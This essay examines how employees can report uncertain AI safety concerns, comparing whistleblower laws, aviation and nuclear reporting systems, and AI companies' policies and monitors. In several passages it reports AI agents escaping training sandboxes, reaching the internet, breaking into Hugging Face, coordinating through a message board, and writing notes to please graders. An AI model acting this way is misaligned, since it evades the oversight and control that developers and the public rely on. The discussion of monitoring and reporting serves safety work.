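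Both explanations could be partly true. A manager who is already annoyed by a memo may fire the person who wrote it over a minor breach of confidentiality, when anyone else would have received a warning. This makes retaliation hard for outsiders to see, and often hard for the manager to recognise in himself. Aschenbrenner's career recovered quickly, and he founded an investment firm, but few engineers could count on such a recovery.

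### The cost of being thought wrong

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tested the conversational AI system LaMDA, concluded from his exchanges with it in 2022 that it was sentient. Most experts think he was mistaken, which makes him a less typical whistleblower. He told his managers first. Google investigated and rejected the claim, then put him on paid leave for breaking confidentiality. He went public that June, and Google dismissed him in July, saying that his claims were wholly unfounded and that he had persistently violated its employment and data security policies.

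Lemoine had transcripts in which LaMDA described feelings and a fear of being switched off. Most researchers found them unconvincing because such a system learns to continue text written by people, who often describe feelings. By Bayes' rule, if a system without feelings would produce these sentences about as often as a system with them, the transcripts are weak evidence, and another hundred of the same kind wouldn't help. The tester with two odd runs is in a better position because she could answer her question by checking the logs.

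Google dismissed Lemoine after he had raised a false alarm and given internal material to outsiders, so it would be unfair to attribute the dismissal to the false alarm alone. The two are hard to separate, though, because his managers might have been more forgiving about the disclosure if they had believed him. Many people also mocked him publicly, which no company policy could have prevented.

Other engineers may have learned from Lemoine's case that a person can be known for years for an odd claim about an AI system, though nobody seems to have measured whether they did. That lesson would be too broad, because the embarrassment of a false alarm depends heavily on how much the report claims and how many people hear it. Lemoine publicly asserted a startling conclusion. An engineer who writes "2 of 200, cause unknown" to a colleague claims almost nothing that could turn out to be false.

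Colleagues can also think a person is wrong when that person is right. Boisjoly was vindicated within a day, but a concern about an AI agent may take months to resolve. During that time, colleagues treat the person who raised it according to whether they believe the concern is correct.

### How sure the law requires someone to be

None of the three main laws and proposals requires a whistleblower to have proof. California's law, as given by FindLaw, requires "reasonable cause to believe". The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), requires "reasonable grounds to believe". The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), still a bill in the U.S. Congress, would cover conduct that a person "reasonably believes" to be a violation or a security flaw.

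| | California's SB 53 | EU directive, applied to the AI Act | Proposed US act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Covers breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | In a Senate committee in July 2026 |
| What people can report | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk"; breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act, including acts that defeat its purpose | Lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI; breaches of federal law; failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger |
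| Who has protection | For dangers, employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents; for breaches of law, all employees | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, trainees, job applicants, shareholders and former staff | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Who can receive the report | California's attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to act | The company's channel or a public authority; the public under certain conditions | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a superior, or a colleague with authority to act |

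A reasonable belief is one that a sensible person could hold with the information available at the time, even if it is mistaken. The European Union (2019) explains this more clearly in its directive's preamble than the American texts do. People keep their protection if they report something inaccurate by honest mistake, and they don't need "positive evidence" if their concerns or suspicions are reasonable. Their motives are irrelevant. Deliberate falsehoods, unsubstantiated rumours and hearsay get no protection.

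No legislator has said what probability counts as reasonable. In the earlier example, a company should check a suspicion that has a 1% chance of being right, but a judge might well find that an engineer who thinks a danger is 1% likely doesn't believe in it. She can partly avoid this problem by reporting what she saw, which she is certain of, and leaving the conclusion open.

Good faith is easier to show than reasonable belief, since it requires only sincerity. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the federal bill as requiring good faith, but the bill's text requires reasonable belief. California uses both standards. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that an employee may use the anonymous internal channel in good faith, but if her belief falls short of reasonable cause and someone works out who she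 is, the new law gives her no claim for retaliation. Employees with weak evidence are the most exposed to this gap.

### Two connections nobody can explain

The belief standard is often the easier half of the test to meet. Suppose an engineer maintains the closed environments in which a large AI company trains its agents. She finds two connections from an agent to an outside website, both of which the environment should have blocked. She doesn't know how the agent got through or what it sent, and nobody seems to have been harmed. The model isn't on sale yet. She tells her manager, who moves her to a duller project a month later.

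**In California**, to claim protection for reporting a danger, the engineer needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. According to the definitions published by FindLaw, that means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. Her logs give her good reason to believe that the agent reached the internet, which fits one of the listed kinds, "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", but its two visits to a website fall far short of the required scale of harm.

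She would have a stronger case if the logs showed the agent attacking a hospital's computers, or if it had found the same way out in a hundred environments. She would have to investigate further to learn that, so the high bar for harm brings back some of the demand for evidence that the belief standard was supposed to remove. The Institute for Law & AI makes a similar criticism, noting that a risk of 49 deaths wouldn't qualify and that New York protects people who report significant harm to even one person.

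It is also unclear whether she counts as a covered employee. The law protects people who report danger if they are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. Read broadly, that includes anyone who works on information security, but it could also mean only a few members of the safety team. A contractor who found the same two connections would probably have no protection under this law, even though AI companies often hire contractors to test models.

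She may do better to report a breach of the law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If her company promises in its framework that agents in training will have no internet access, she may have reasonable cause to believe that it has broken that promise, and therefore the law. All employees are protected when they make such reports, including to a manager. Her protection could therefore depend on the wording of a company document that she may never have read, and vague wording would leave her less protected.

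She might also ask whether the agent deceived anyone. A model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls can count as a critical safety incident, which the company has to report to the state within 15 days. But the deception must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased, and deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. She doesn't yet know how the agent got out, so she can't say whether it deceived anyone.

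In Europe, say in Dublin under an Irish contract, her uncertainty matters less. The directive covers reasonable suspicions about past breaches, and about future breaches only if they are very likely. She has seen the logs herself, so her report isn't hearsay, and she doesn't have to explain how the agent got out.

She needs a rule that the company may have broken. Article 87 of the AI Act, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the directive to breaches of the Act. Koivula and Koch, in a guide for potential whistleblowers, give the example of an employee who reports that a powerful general-purpose model has inadequate cybersecurity. Two unexplained connections might well support a suspicion of inadequate cybersecurity if the model were on sale in the EU. But hers isn't on sale, and Koivula and Koch say it is unclear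 whether risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model would qualify. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also in training and testing when they got out, so some of the most serious incidents so far could fall outside the directive.

If the directive does apply, she can choose between the company's own channel and a public authority. The EU's AI Office, which began enforcing the Act in August 2026, has a reporting tool. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says that people who use it should hear within 14 working days whether the office can handle their case, and get feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. She can go public if nobody takes appropriate action within the time allowed, or immediately if she has reason to believe the danger is imminent. Three months is a long wait for this kind of problem, since at OpenAI less than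 seven weeks passed between the first known observation of forbidden internet access and the attack on Hugging Face.

The directive takes effect through national laws, which adds some uncertainty. Koivula and Koch warned that some countries might be slow to add the AI Act to theirs. When they wrote, Ireland had not yet named a body to receive reports about AI, although its Protected Disclosures Commissioner lets people ask beforehand whether their report would qualify.

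Under the proposed US act, she might fare best by describing the connections as a security problem. The bill covers any lapse in security that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means. If an agent can reach the internet from a closed environment, someone might be able to get a model out the same way. "Potentially" is a low standard, and the bill sets no minimum number of deaths.

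The same observation is harder to report as a danger to the public. The bill protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, argue that a whistleblower would therefore have to show both that the danger existed and that the company dealt with it badly. An employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. They want Congress to delete the phrase.

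The wording also creates a timing problem. When she finds the connections, her company hasn't failed to respond, because nobody else knows about them. Read literally, this part of the bill would protect her first report less than a second one made after her manager ignored the first. A court might read it more generously, but an engineer deciding whether to speak up early would want to know in advance how well she is protected.

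The federal bill would protect more people than California's law does. It covers contractors, and it would cover the engineer whatever team she was on. As Gitau and colleagues point out, it doesn't clearly cover people at independent organisations that test a company's models under a partnership, even though these testers may be the first to see a problem. It also wouldn't protect the engineer if she went to a journalist.

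None of this takes effect unless Congress passes the bill. Senators from both parties introduced it in May 2025, and PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed it in committee in July 2026. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a broader draft law from June, also has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers.

Lemoine's claim would have failed the same part of the test in all three places. A chatbot having feelings is not in itself a danger to the public or a breach of these laws, even if an engineer sincerely and reasonably believes that it has them.

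### What protection is worth

If the engineer's report does qualify, in California she must still show that it more likely than not contributed to her move to the duller project. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have moved her anyway for legitimate reasons. Most of the burden falls on the more powerful side, the reverse of what Thiokol's engineers faced. The federal bill uses a similar test, and the directive also shifts the burden to the employer.

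Such a rule could matter a great deal in a dispute like Aschenbrenner's, where the employer had another reason for the dismissal. He would have had to prove only that his memo contributed to the dismissal, not that the leak was a pretext. OpenAI would then have had to show convincingly that it would have dismissed him for the leak alone. The federal bill would also clearly cover a warning about foreign spies stealing AI technology.

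The penalties are weaker than the burden of proof suggests. California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each violation, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Lawsuits are a better deterrent because a court can award damages and legal fees and order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues. The federal bill offers reinstatement and twice the lost pay. Gitau and colleagues note that courts haven't settled whether such remedies include unvested shares, which can be worth more than the salary at an AI company. The bill also does nothing for an engineer whose right to stay in the country depends on her job.

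A strong whistleblower law can still fail to protect people if it defines who is covered too narrowly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies. Gitau and colleagues report that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the act were dismissed, many because the person worked for a subsidiary rather than the publicly traded company itself. Congress later amended the law to include subsidiaries. Engineers who bring the first cases under SB 53 may similarly not know whether they are covered employees until a court decides.

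Even a clear win in court may not repair a career, because a court can't make colleagues trust someone again or make another company hire them, as Krupski's two victories show.

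## What organisations do to get earlier reports

Legal protection mostly helps people after they have reported a problem and suffered for it. Employers can act sooner by making it less risky to report an uncertain concern and by deciding in advance what happens until it is resolved. Airlines and nuclear plants have tried this for decades, while AI companies started recently and have published much less about the results.

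### Reports that go to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport in Virginia hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

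The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) paid NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else can use it to report "actual or potential" safety problems, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, explains that the FAA chose NASA because it realised people wouldn't trust a system run by the agency that punishes them.

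NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. Two analysts with long experience in aviation read it within five working days and decide how to handle it.
2. If it points to a hazard, NASA alerts an organisation that can fix it, without identifying the reporter.
3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up details.
4. NASA sends the part of the form with the reporter's name back as proof of filing, and destroys the original.

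The telephone call is especially useful when the evidence is weak. If the tester with two odd runs in two hundred sent an anonymous note, the reader might be unable to ask which version of the agent she had used. ASRS reporters give their names and rely on NASA to keep them secret. NASA says it has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

Reporters also get some immunity. The FAA won't fine a person or suspend a licence for breaking an aviation rule if:

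- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the person was unqualified;
- the FAA hasn't found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person reported it to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

NASA's reporting deadline gives pilots a reason to report quickly. A pilot who strays from her assigned altitude can protect her licence by writing to NASA that week, but not if she waits a month to see whether anyone noticed. An AI company could make a similar offer to an engineer who accidentally leaves a test environment open to the internet. The offer would give less incentive to a tester who has broken no rule and so has no penalty to escape.

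The immunity also doesn't bind the pilot's employer, so many airlines run their own programmes, in which the company, the FAA and a union review reports together. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* quotes the FAA's rule that these programmes should correct problems rather than discipline people.

Pilots and other staff sent ASRS about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally send more than 10,000 a month, with over 2.3 million in total. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts. After one in 2023, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge a painted X so that pilots wouldn't mistake a closed stretch of pavement for a taxiway. NASA says ASRS reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which restricts distractions during critical parts of a flight.

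The evidence is good that people will report minor problems when they trust the recipient, but it is much harder to show that ASRS has prevented accidents. NASA calls the number prevented "unknowable". Aircraft, training and air traffic control have all improved since ASRS began in 1976, and no comparable country made the same improvements without a reporting system.

The system requires expert staff, and the FAA gives up some penalties. The reports may also be less accurate because NASA doesn't verify them, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. Once NASA has destroyed the reporter's name and the original report, nobody can ask the reporter new questions.

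### Why the number of reports isn't an accident rate

The number of reports depends on how many incidents happen and what share of them people report. Suppose an airline has 1,000 incidents in a year and its staff report 20% of them, or 200. The next year, incidents fall by 20% to 800, but staff trust the system more and report 30% of them, so reports rise by 20% to 240.

Real changes in the number of reports have had different causes. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39% that NASA (2021) attributes to reduced flying during the pandemic. In Switzerland, reports have risen since 2019, and FOCA, the Swiss aviation regulator, thinks the main reason is a better reporting culture. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* describes a fall in reports from American charter operators as an encouraging sign of effective safety measures.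 The foundation also plans to check that "Reporting Fatigue" isn't a factor, since reports would also fall if people got tired of reporting.

The FAA advises against using counts from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to estimate trends or how common each kind of incident is. It notes that some people have never heard of the system and that groups within aviation differ in how motivated they are to report. A few people may also report mainly to protect themselves after breaking a rule, though the FAA thinks this is becoming rarer. Less than 20% of reports then enter the public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. The reports are better for finding hazards to investigate. One report of a confusing taxiway marking can be enough to get someone to inspect it.

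An AI company that rewards team leaders for having few safety reports makes the same mistake, with worse effects. The easiest way for leaders to earn the reward is to discourage reporting, for example by looking annoyed when someone brings them a strange transcript.

### A low threshold at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants have a corrective action programme, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines in *Corrective Action Program* as the system by which a plant finds and fixes problems. Staff enter a problem, such as a leaking valve, and others judge how serious it is, set a priority and track it until it is fixed. Under an inspection procedure (NRC, 2013), NRC inspectors check that plants identify problems "at an appropriate threshold" and enter them in the programme. A later version of the NRC procedure also has inspectors confirm that the plant has a "safety conscious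 work environment", roughly one where staff feel free to raise concerns.

The programme separates noticing a problem from judging its severity. That would suit the AI employees who told AIWI, the Berlin whistleblower group, that they doubted their ability to judge risks. They could report what they saw and leave the judgement to someone with more information.

But somebody has to process all the minor entries. NEI, the nuclear industry's trade association, published a bulletin on cutting this work, *Reduce Cumulative Impact from the Corrective Action Program*. Smaller organisations may not have the resources to run such a system, and research reactors lacked the resources for one on the scale of a power plant's. A research reactor at the US standards institute had to rebuild its programme after an incident in February 2021. In *NCNR Corrective Action Program Implementation*, a presentation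 about the rebuilding, Gahan (2023) describes the old programme as ineffective and badly run, and says its failure had taught staff to see it as "at best, a paperwork exercise". Once staff see reporting that way, a low reporting threshold won't bring in many useful reports.

### Rust that people had seen

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only the lining was left in the damaged area, about 9.5 mm of stainless steel that was not designed to hold the vessel together. If the lining had failed, the reactor would have lost cooling water and the plant would have had to rely on its emergency systems, according to the NRC.

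The acid came from the cooling water, which contains boric acid to help control the reactor. Water had leaked through cracks around nozzles in the lid and evaporated, leaving the acid behind. In 1993, the industry and the NRC had considered whether such leaks could badly corrode a lid. They concluded that this was unlikely because somebody would detect the leak first, as *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* explains.

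A report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, includes a picture of rust and boric acid on the lid "as Shown to Resident Inspector" during a refuelling shutdown in 2000. The resident inspector is the NRC's representative at a plant, so this evidence had reached the regulator two years before workers found the cavity.

The NRC's task force concluded that the event was preventable. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* gives its three causes:

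- The NRC, the owner and the industry did not properly review and follow up what had happened at other plants.
- The owner did not make sure that safety issues got enough attention.
- The NRC did not bring together information it already had, or could have had, when it judged how safe the plant was.

None of these failures involved a worker staying silent. A lower reporting threshold would have produced more records of rust, but the people reading them would still have had to ask where the rust was coming from. The 1993 conclusion may have made that question seem less urgent, since anyone who believed it could assume that a serious leak would already have been found. The NRC was not satisfied until 2009 that the owner had fixed its organisational problems.

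Davis-Besse shows that a company has to check what happened to its reports as well as how many it received. For example, it could pick 20 closed reports at random each month and have someone from another team check whether the explanation accounts for everything the reporter saw. The case doesn't show that low-threshold reporting is useless, because nobody knows how many problems such systems have caught at other plants.

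### Hotlines and later lawsuits

Many companies have a hotline for staff to report misconduct. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. Companies with more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites this result in favour of better reporting systems.

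In a 2018 article for *Harvard Business Review*, Stubben and Welch compared companies one standard deviation apart in their use of internal reporting hotlines. Over three years, the companies with more reports had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

The result is good evidence against treating a busy hotline as a sign of a bad company. It doesn't prove that the reports prevented lawsuits, because good management could cause both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Suppose companies with attentive managers have 20 reports and two lawsuits a year, while companies with inattentive managers have ten reports and four lawsuits. The companies with more reports have half as many lawsuits, but if their managers avoid lawsuits by training staff well, closing the hotlines wouldn't change the number of lawsuits.

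The bias could also run in the opposite direction and hide some of a hotline's benefit, because companies with more misconduct should have more to report and more lawsuits. Statistical controls can reduce both biases but can't adjust for differences that nobody measured. A company with many sites could get stronger evidence by introducing a new hotline at randomly chosen sites first.

These hotlines also deal with problems very different from those at an AI lab. Hotline reports often concern harassment, theft or disputes with a manager, and a company can avoid a lawsuit by settling such a complaint early without changing anything else. But an unreliable AI agent may harm people who never find out why and never sue.

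### Training people to speak up

Hospitals have put a lot of effort into teaching staff to challenge colleagues. A typical course gives staff phrases for raising a concern and lets them practise on actors or in a simulated emergency. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions to improve psychological safety, speaking up and voice behaviour* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) covers 14 interventions, most of which included some training. Only some produced improvements. Many of the studies lacked objective measures, so a positive result could just mean that people felt more willing to speak up after the course. O'Donovan and McAuliffe doubted that education alone could change such deeply rooted behaviour.

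A well-designed experiment found no benefit from a workshop on speaking up. In *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016), Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues randomly assigned practising anaesthetists to attend the workshop either before or after a simulated case. Those who attended beforehand did not challenge their colleagues' questionable decisions detectably more often or better than those who hadn't yet attended. The trial was small and could have missed a modest effect, but it would probably have detected a large one.

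By contrast, a few sentences from the surgeon made a large difference in the experiment by Salazar and colleagues with medical students. The two studies differ too much to compare directly. Students, for example, may be more easily swayed than experienced doctors. Still, a company with one afternoon for training might do better to train the people who receive concerns. Training the junior person doesn't change how her boss responds, and she bears the consequences if the new phrases don't work on him.

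### Help for people who aren't sure

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes a way to help people who don't want to be the first to speak. They deposit an allegation or suspicion with a trusted intermediary, who passes it on only under conditions agreed in advance, usually that someone else has deposited a matching one. The paper's main example is sexual harassment, where a woman may doubt that anyone will believe her alone but would come forward if she knew of a second victim.

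This addresses the embarrassment of a false alarm, because a suspicion that nobody else shares never reaches the reporter's colleagues. It is less suited to rare technical faults. Suppose 20 people test an agent, and each has a 5% chance of seeing a sign of a certain fault:

| How many people see the sign | Probability | What the escrow does |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 36% | Nothing |
| One person | 38% | Holds the report |
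| Two or more | 26% | Passes the reports on, if everyone deposits one |

In 38% of cases, only one person has noticed anything, and she would deposit her report in the escrow and wait for a match that never comes. She might feel she had done her duty, so the escrow could delay a report she would otherwise have sent. Matches are probably less likely than in harassment cases, because a harasser may well have several victims, while perhaps only one tester will ever read a particular transcript.

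A company could reduce the problem by releasing every report a week before launch, with or without a match. It would also need someone who can recognise a match. One tester may write that the agent opened a password file and another that it read an access key, and a keyword search would miss the connection. If deposits are easy to make, people will deposit fainter suspicions, and a match between two of them will be weaker evidence. There is no good evidence yet on how an escrow performs with technical safety concerns.

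AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions over a secure platform, without revealing confidential information. AIWI and the insider choose the experts together, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). Nathan Labenz, the GPT-4 tester who turned to friends in AI safety when OpenAI wouldn't answer his questions, might have used a service like this.

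The service could lower the reporting threshold for someone who doesn't trust her own judgement. If an expert tells her that an agent has no good reason to open password files, she no longer has to wonder whether she is being silly. But the expert can't see the transcript if it is confidential and can't search the company's logs, so the expert can often tell her only whether such behaviour could matter, not whether it happened. AIWI's description doesn't include figures on how many people have used the service or what they did next.

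Getting legal advice also delays reports. AIWI recommends that insiders consult an independent lawyer before they escalate a high-stakes concern, even inside their own company, which is sensible for someone who might lose their job. A company that wants to hear about oddities the same day therefore has to convince its staff that they can mention them without consulting a lawyer first.

### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

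After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded the automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. The most severe alerts, such as one about an agent breaching a critical security boundary, page responders at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show that the alert is false within another 30 minutes, they "are expected to pause the relevant activity".

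The rule moves the burden of proof to the people who want to continue. Suppose that after half an hour the responders think there is a 5% chance that an agent has escaped. Under an ordinary procedure, someone would have to argue for stopping, and a 5% chance sounds like a weak reason to stop. Under the new rule, they should pause, because a 95% chance of a false alarm isn't conclusive. The rule would stop an OpenAI experiment when the data are inconclusive, which is how Thiokol's managers judged the data before they let Challenger launch.

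Suppose, as a rough illustration, that OpenAI gets 100 severe alerts a month, two of them real, and responders can clear 80 of the 98 false ones in time. They pause work for the other 20, 18 of which are false. If each needless pause lasts six hours, the company loses 108 hours of experiments a month. This is a nuisance, but each pause interrupts a single experiment, which can resume afterwards. If responders could clear only 20 of the false alerts, there would be 78 needless pauses, and researchers would soon ask for a different rule.

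Several details could weaken the new rule, most importantly that OpenAI hasn't defined a false positive. On 27 June, responders correctly traced an alert about network scanning to a test of hacking ability, then advised that the test need not stop. The scanning was real, so the alert could count as true, and the new rule would then require a pause. But a responder could also call the alert false because hacking tests are supposed to involve scanning. A good rule would specify that finding the cause of an alert isn't enough to treat it as harmless.

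The rule also applies only to the most severe alerts, so whoever sets an alert's severity decides whether the rule applies. When OpenAI described the rule in August, it was still extending the monitors to all work in which models use tools. It was also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers the page.

Some evidence suggests that the system works in practice. In September, monitors quickly caught an agent reaching the internet, and OpenAI paused training. One success doesn't show how often responders have let something continue, and OpenAI hasn't published the number of pages, pauses or false alarms.

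### Does the rule cover a hunch?

OpenAI says the 30-minute clock starts when a monitor pages the responders, and its description includes no way for a worried employee to start it.

In a separate plan for handling misbehaving models, OpenAI says it wants cases found by "automated monitoring or employee detection" to be triaged and escalated appropriately. It also plans to define which behaviours require escalation, such as attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. A tester who sees one agent leave a note for another would therefore have a good case for escalation, but the staff who felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off would not, because they couldn't name a behaviour on the list. OpenAI has announced no deadline or default pause for employees' observations.

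An organisation could close much of the gap by letting any employee page the same responders about something she has seen. The responders would get more false alarms, and someone would have to decide which work to pause when a concern is vague. A milder version would entitle the employee to have someone look at the relevant logs within a day. This would help the tester with two odd runs more than a pause would.

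### What OpenAI promises its staff

OpenAI employees can also report a hunch through the company's general procedure for raising concerns. In April 2024, OpenAI opened its Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports at any hour (OpenAI, 2026). In OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), the entry for AI safety covered violations of laws, regulations or company policies. The revised *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) also covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology could pose a risk of harm, even if nobody has broken a rule. It encourages people to speak up about something that "feels off".

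The standard of evidence is low. People act in good faith if they reasonably believe that an AI safety concern needs more attention, and OpenAI prohibits retaliation against them. Its definition of retaliation includes subtle forms such as isolating someone. But the policy treats safety concerns differently from misconduct in ways that matter to someone in a hurry:

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
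|---|---|---|
| Usual route | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal or the Integrity Line | Ordinary discussion at work, then Compliance or the Integrity Line |
| First reply | Within two business days, as an aim | No stated time |
| Update | Within 30 days, except in unusual circumstances | Anonymous reporters hear when the review is over |
| What the company does | Investigates and tries to determine whether someone broke a rule | Checks whether the right people are deciding with enough information |

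OpenAI says the second process is not a formal investigation. If the reviewers find that the right people have made or are making the decision, they may take no further action. Otherwise they can take the concern to senior leaders, the company's safety advisory group or a committee of the board.

This kind of review would help when a concern hasn't reached the people in charge. It might have alerted OpenAI's leaders to the message board that agents were using in June. It would have done little about the GPT-4o update, because the people who approved the release already knew the testers were uneasy and overruled them. A reviewer could have confirmed that the right people made the decision and knew what the testers thought. The policy also doesn't provide for delaying a release during the review.

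AIWI, which had sent OpenAI its criticisms of the 2024 policy, judged that the new policy at least partly met eight of its 13 recommendations. It praised the separate category for AI safety and the new deadlines, though OpenAI lists those deadlines only under misconduct. But it found no way to appeal, no figures on how well the system works, and no clear statement that employees can enforce the policy's promises in court. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the criticism.

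### Anthropic's flags, and what other companies publish

Anthropic's published reporting policy is narrower than OpenAI's. It covers failures to follow the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks. An employee who knows that the company skipped a required test could use it, but one who has only seen two odd transcripts has no broken rule to report. Anthropic may have broader rules, since AIWI notes that it has an internal whistleblowing policy that the public can't read.

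In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that reviewers had wrongly dismissed automated flags on some training environments and announced that it was tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It hasn't published the new criteria.

Whatever standards Anthropic sets for reviewing flags, it will need a way to tell whether reviewers are applying them. It could reread some of the dismissed flags, but this works slowly when real problems are rare. If a careless reviewer dismisses all 1,000 flags she receives, including ten real ones, a colleague who rereads 50 at random has only a 40% chance of finding even one of the ten. A better test would be to add 20 flags that the company already knows are real. A reviewer who judges 90% of flags correctly should escalate about 18 of them, while the careless one would escalate none.

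Some of Anthropic's other measures put the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed. In April 2026, it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks. Each flagged environment had to pass a new review before returning to training. After the summer's incidents, it kept some high-risk environments out of use until a person had checked them. For its model tests, it built a monitor that blocks an apparent escape attempt, ends the task and then alerts a human, so the agent stops without anyone first having to persuade others that it should.

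Anthropic has also acted on a model's behaviour before any serious harm occurred. In February, while training a model called Mythos Preview, it noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model was learning to please its graders, so it threw away three days of training and changed the environments. It doesn't say whether an employee or an automated monitor noticed first, or how much checking came before the decision. The three days are still one of the few published figures for how much training is lost by acting early.

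For other companies, the public has mostly promises. AIWI rates six developers on what they disclose about their whistleblowing systems:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms that it has a policy | Yes | Yes |
| Publishes the full policy | Yes | No |
| Publishes results, such as numbers of reports and outcomes | No | No |

These ratings measure openness, not quality, so a company with a secret policy may treat its staff well. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, has also surveyed the companies about their rules. It asked whether they explicitly protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, without requiring certainty. At least two companies answered yes in its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), from July, and at least four did in its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025),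 from November. These answers are self-reported and don't show that any employee has relied on the protection.

AIWI has some evidence that employees don't trust such promises. One insider told it that using the official channel would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Another felt uncomfortable even asking how the procedure works. According to a former insider, managers at one company automatically found out when somebody took the training on whistleblowing. These are comments from a few people who chose to answer a whistleblowing group's questions, but a company would want to know about such concerns before it took a lack of reports to mean that all was well.

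Companies could publish the number of reports, how long people waited for an answer, how often a report changed a decision, and how many of the people who reported had left a year later. None of this would reveal a trade secret. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Readers would need to treat the numbers with the same caution as NASA's, since a rise in reports could mean more problems or more trust.

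### Too many alarms

The practical objection to all these schemes is that lower thresholds will cause alarm fatigue. Hospitals have the best data on this. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the patient monitors in five intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms. Most were silent, but there were still 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Of the 12,671 irregular-heartbeat alarms the researchers checked, 88.8% were false.

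Too many alarms seem to slow people's responses. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly to an alarm when they had recently had more alarms that required no action. The study was observational, so busier shifts might explain part of the delay, but the pattern is consistent with alarm fatigue.

Alarm fatigue is, however, a greater danger with automated monitors, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, than with employees' hunches. A patient monitor can sound 187 times a day automatically, but an employee has to write a report and risk looking foolish, which limits how many she sends. Anthropic already had this problem by spring 2026, when it was producing training environments faster than its staff could check the flags.

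NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) uses triage to handle a large number of reports from people. In February 2026, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 246 reports. Most of the others presumably described real events that didn't need urgent action. ASRS can still be useful with so few alerts because a first reading takes little time compared with a full investigation. If two analysts at a company each spent ten minutes on every report, 20 reports a day would take less than seven hours of work, about one full-time job.

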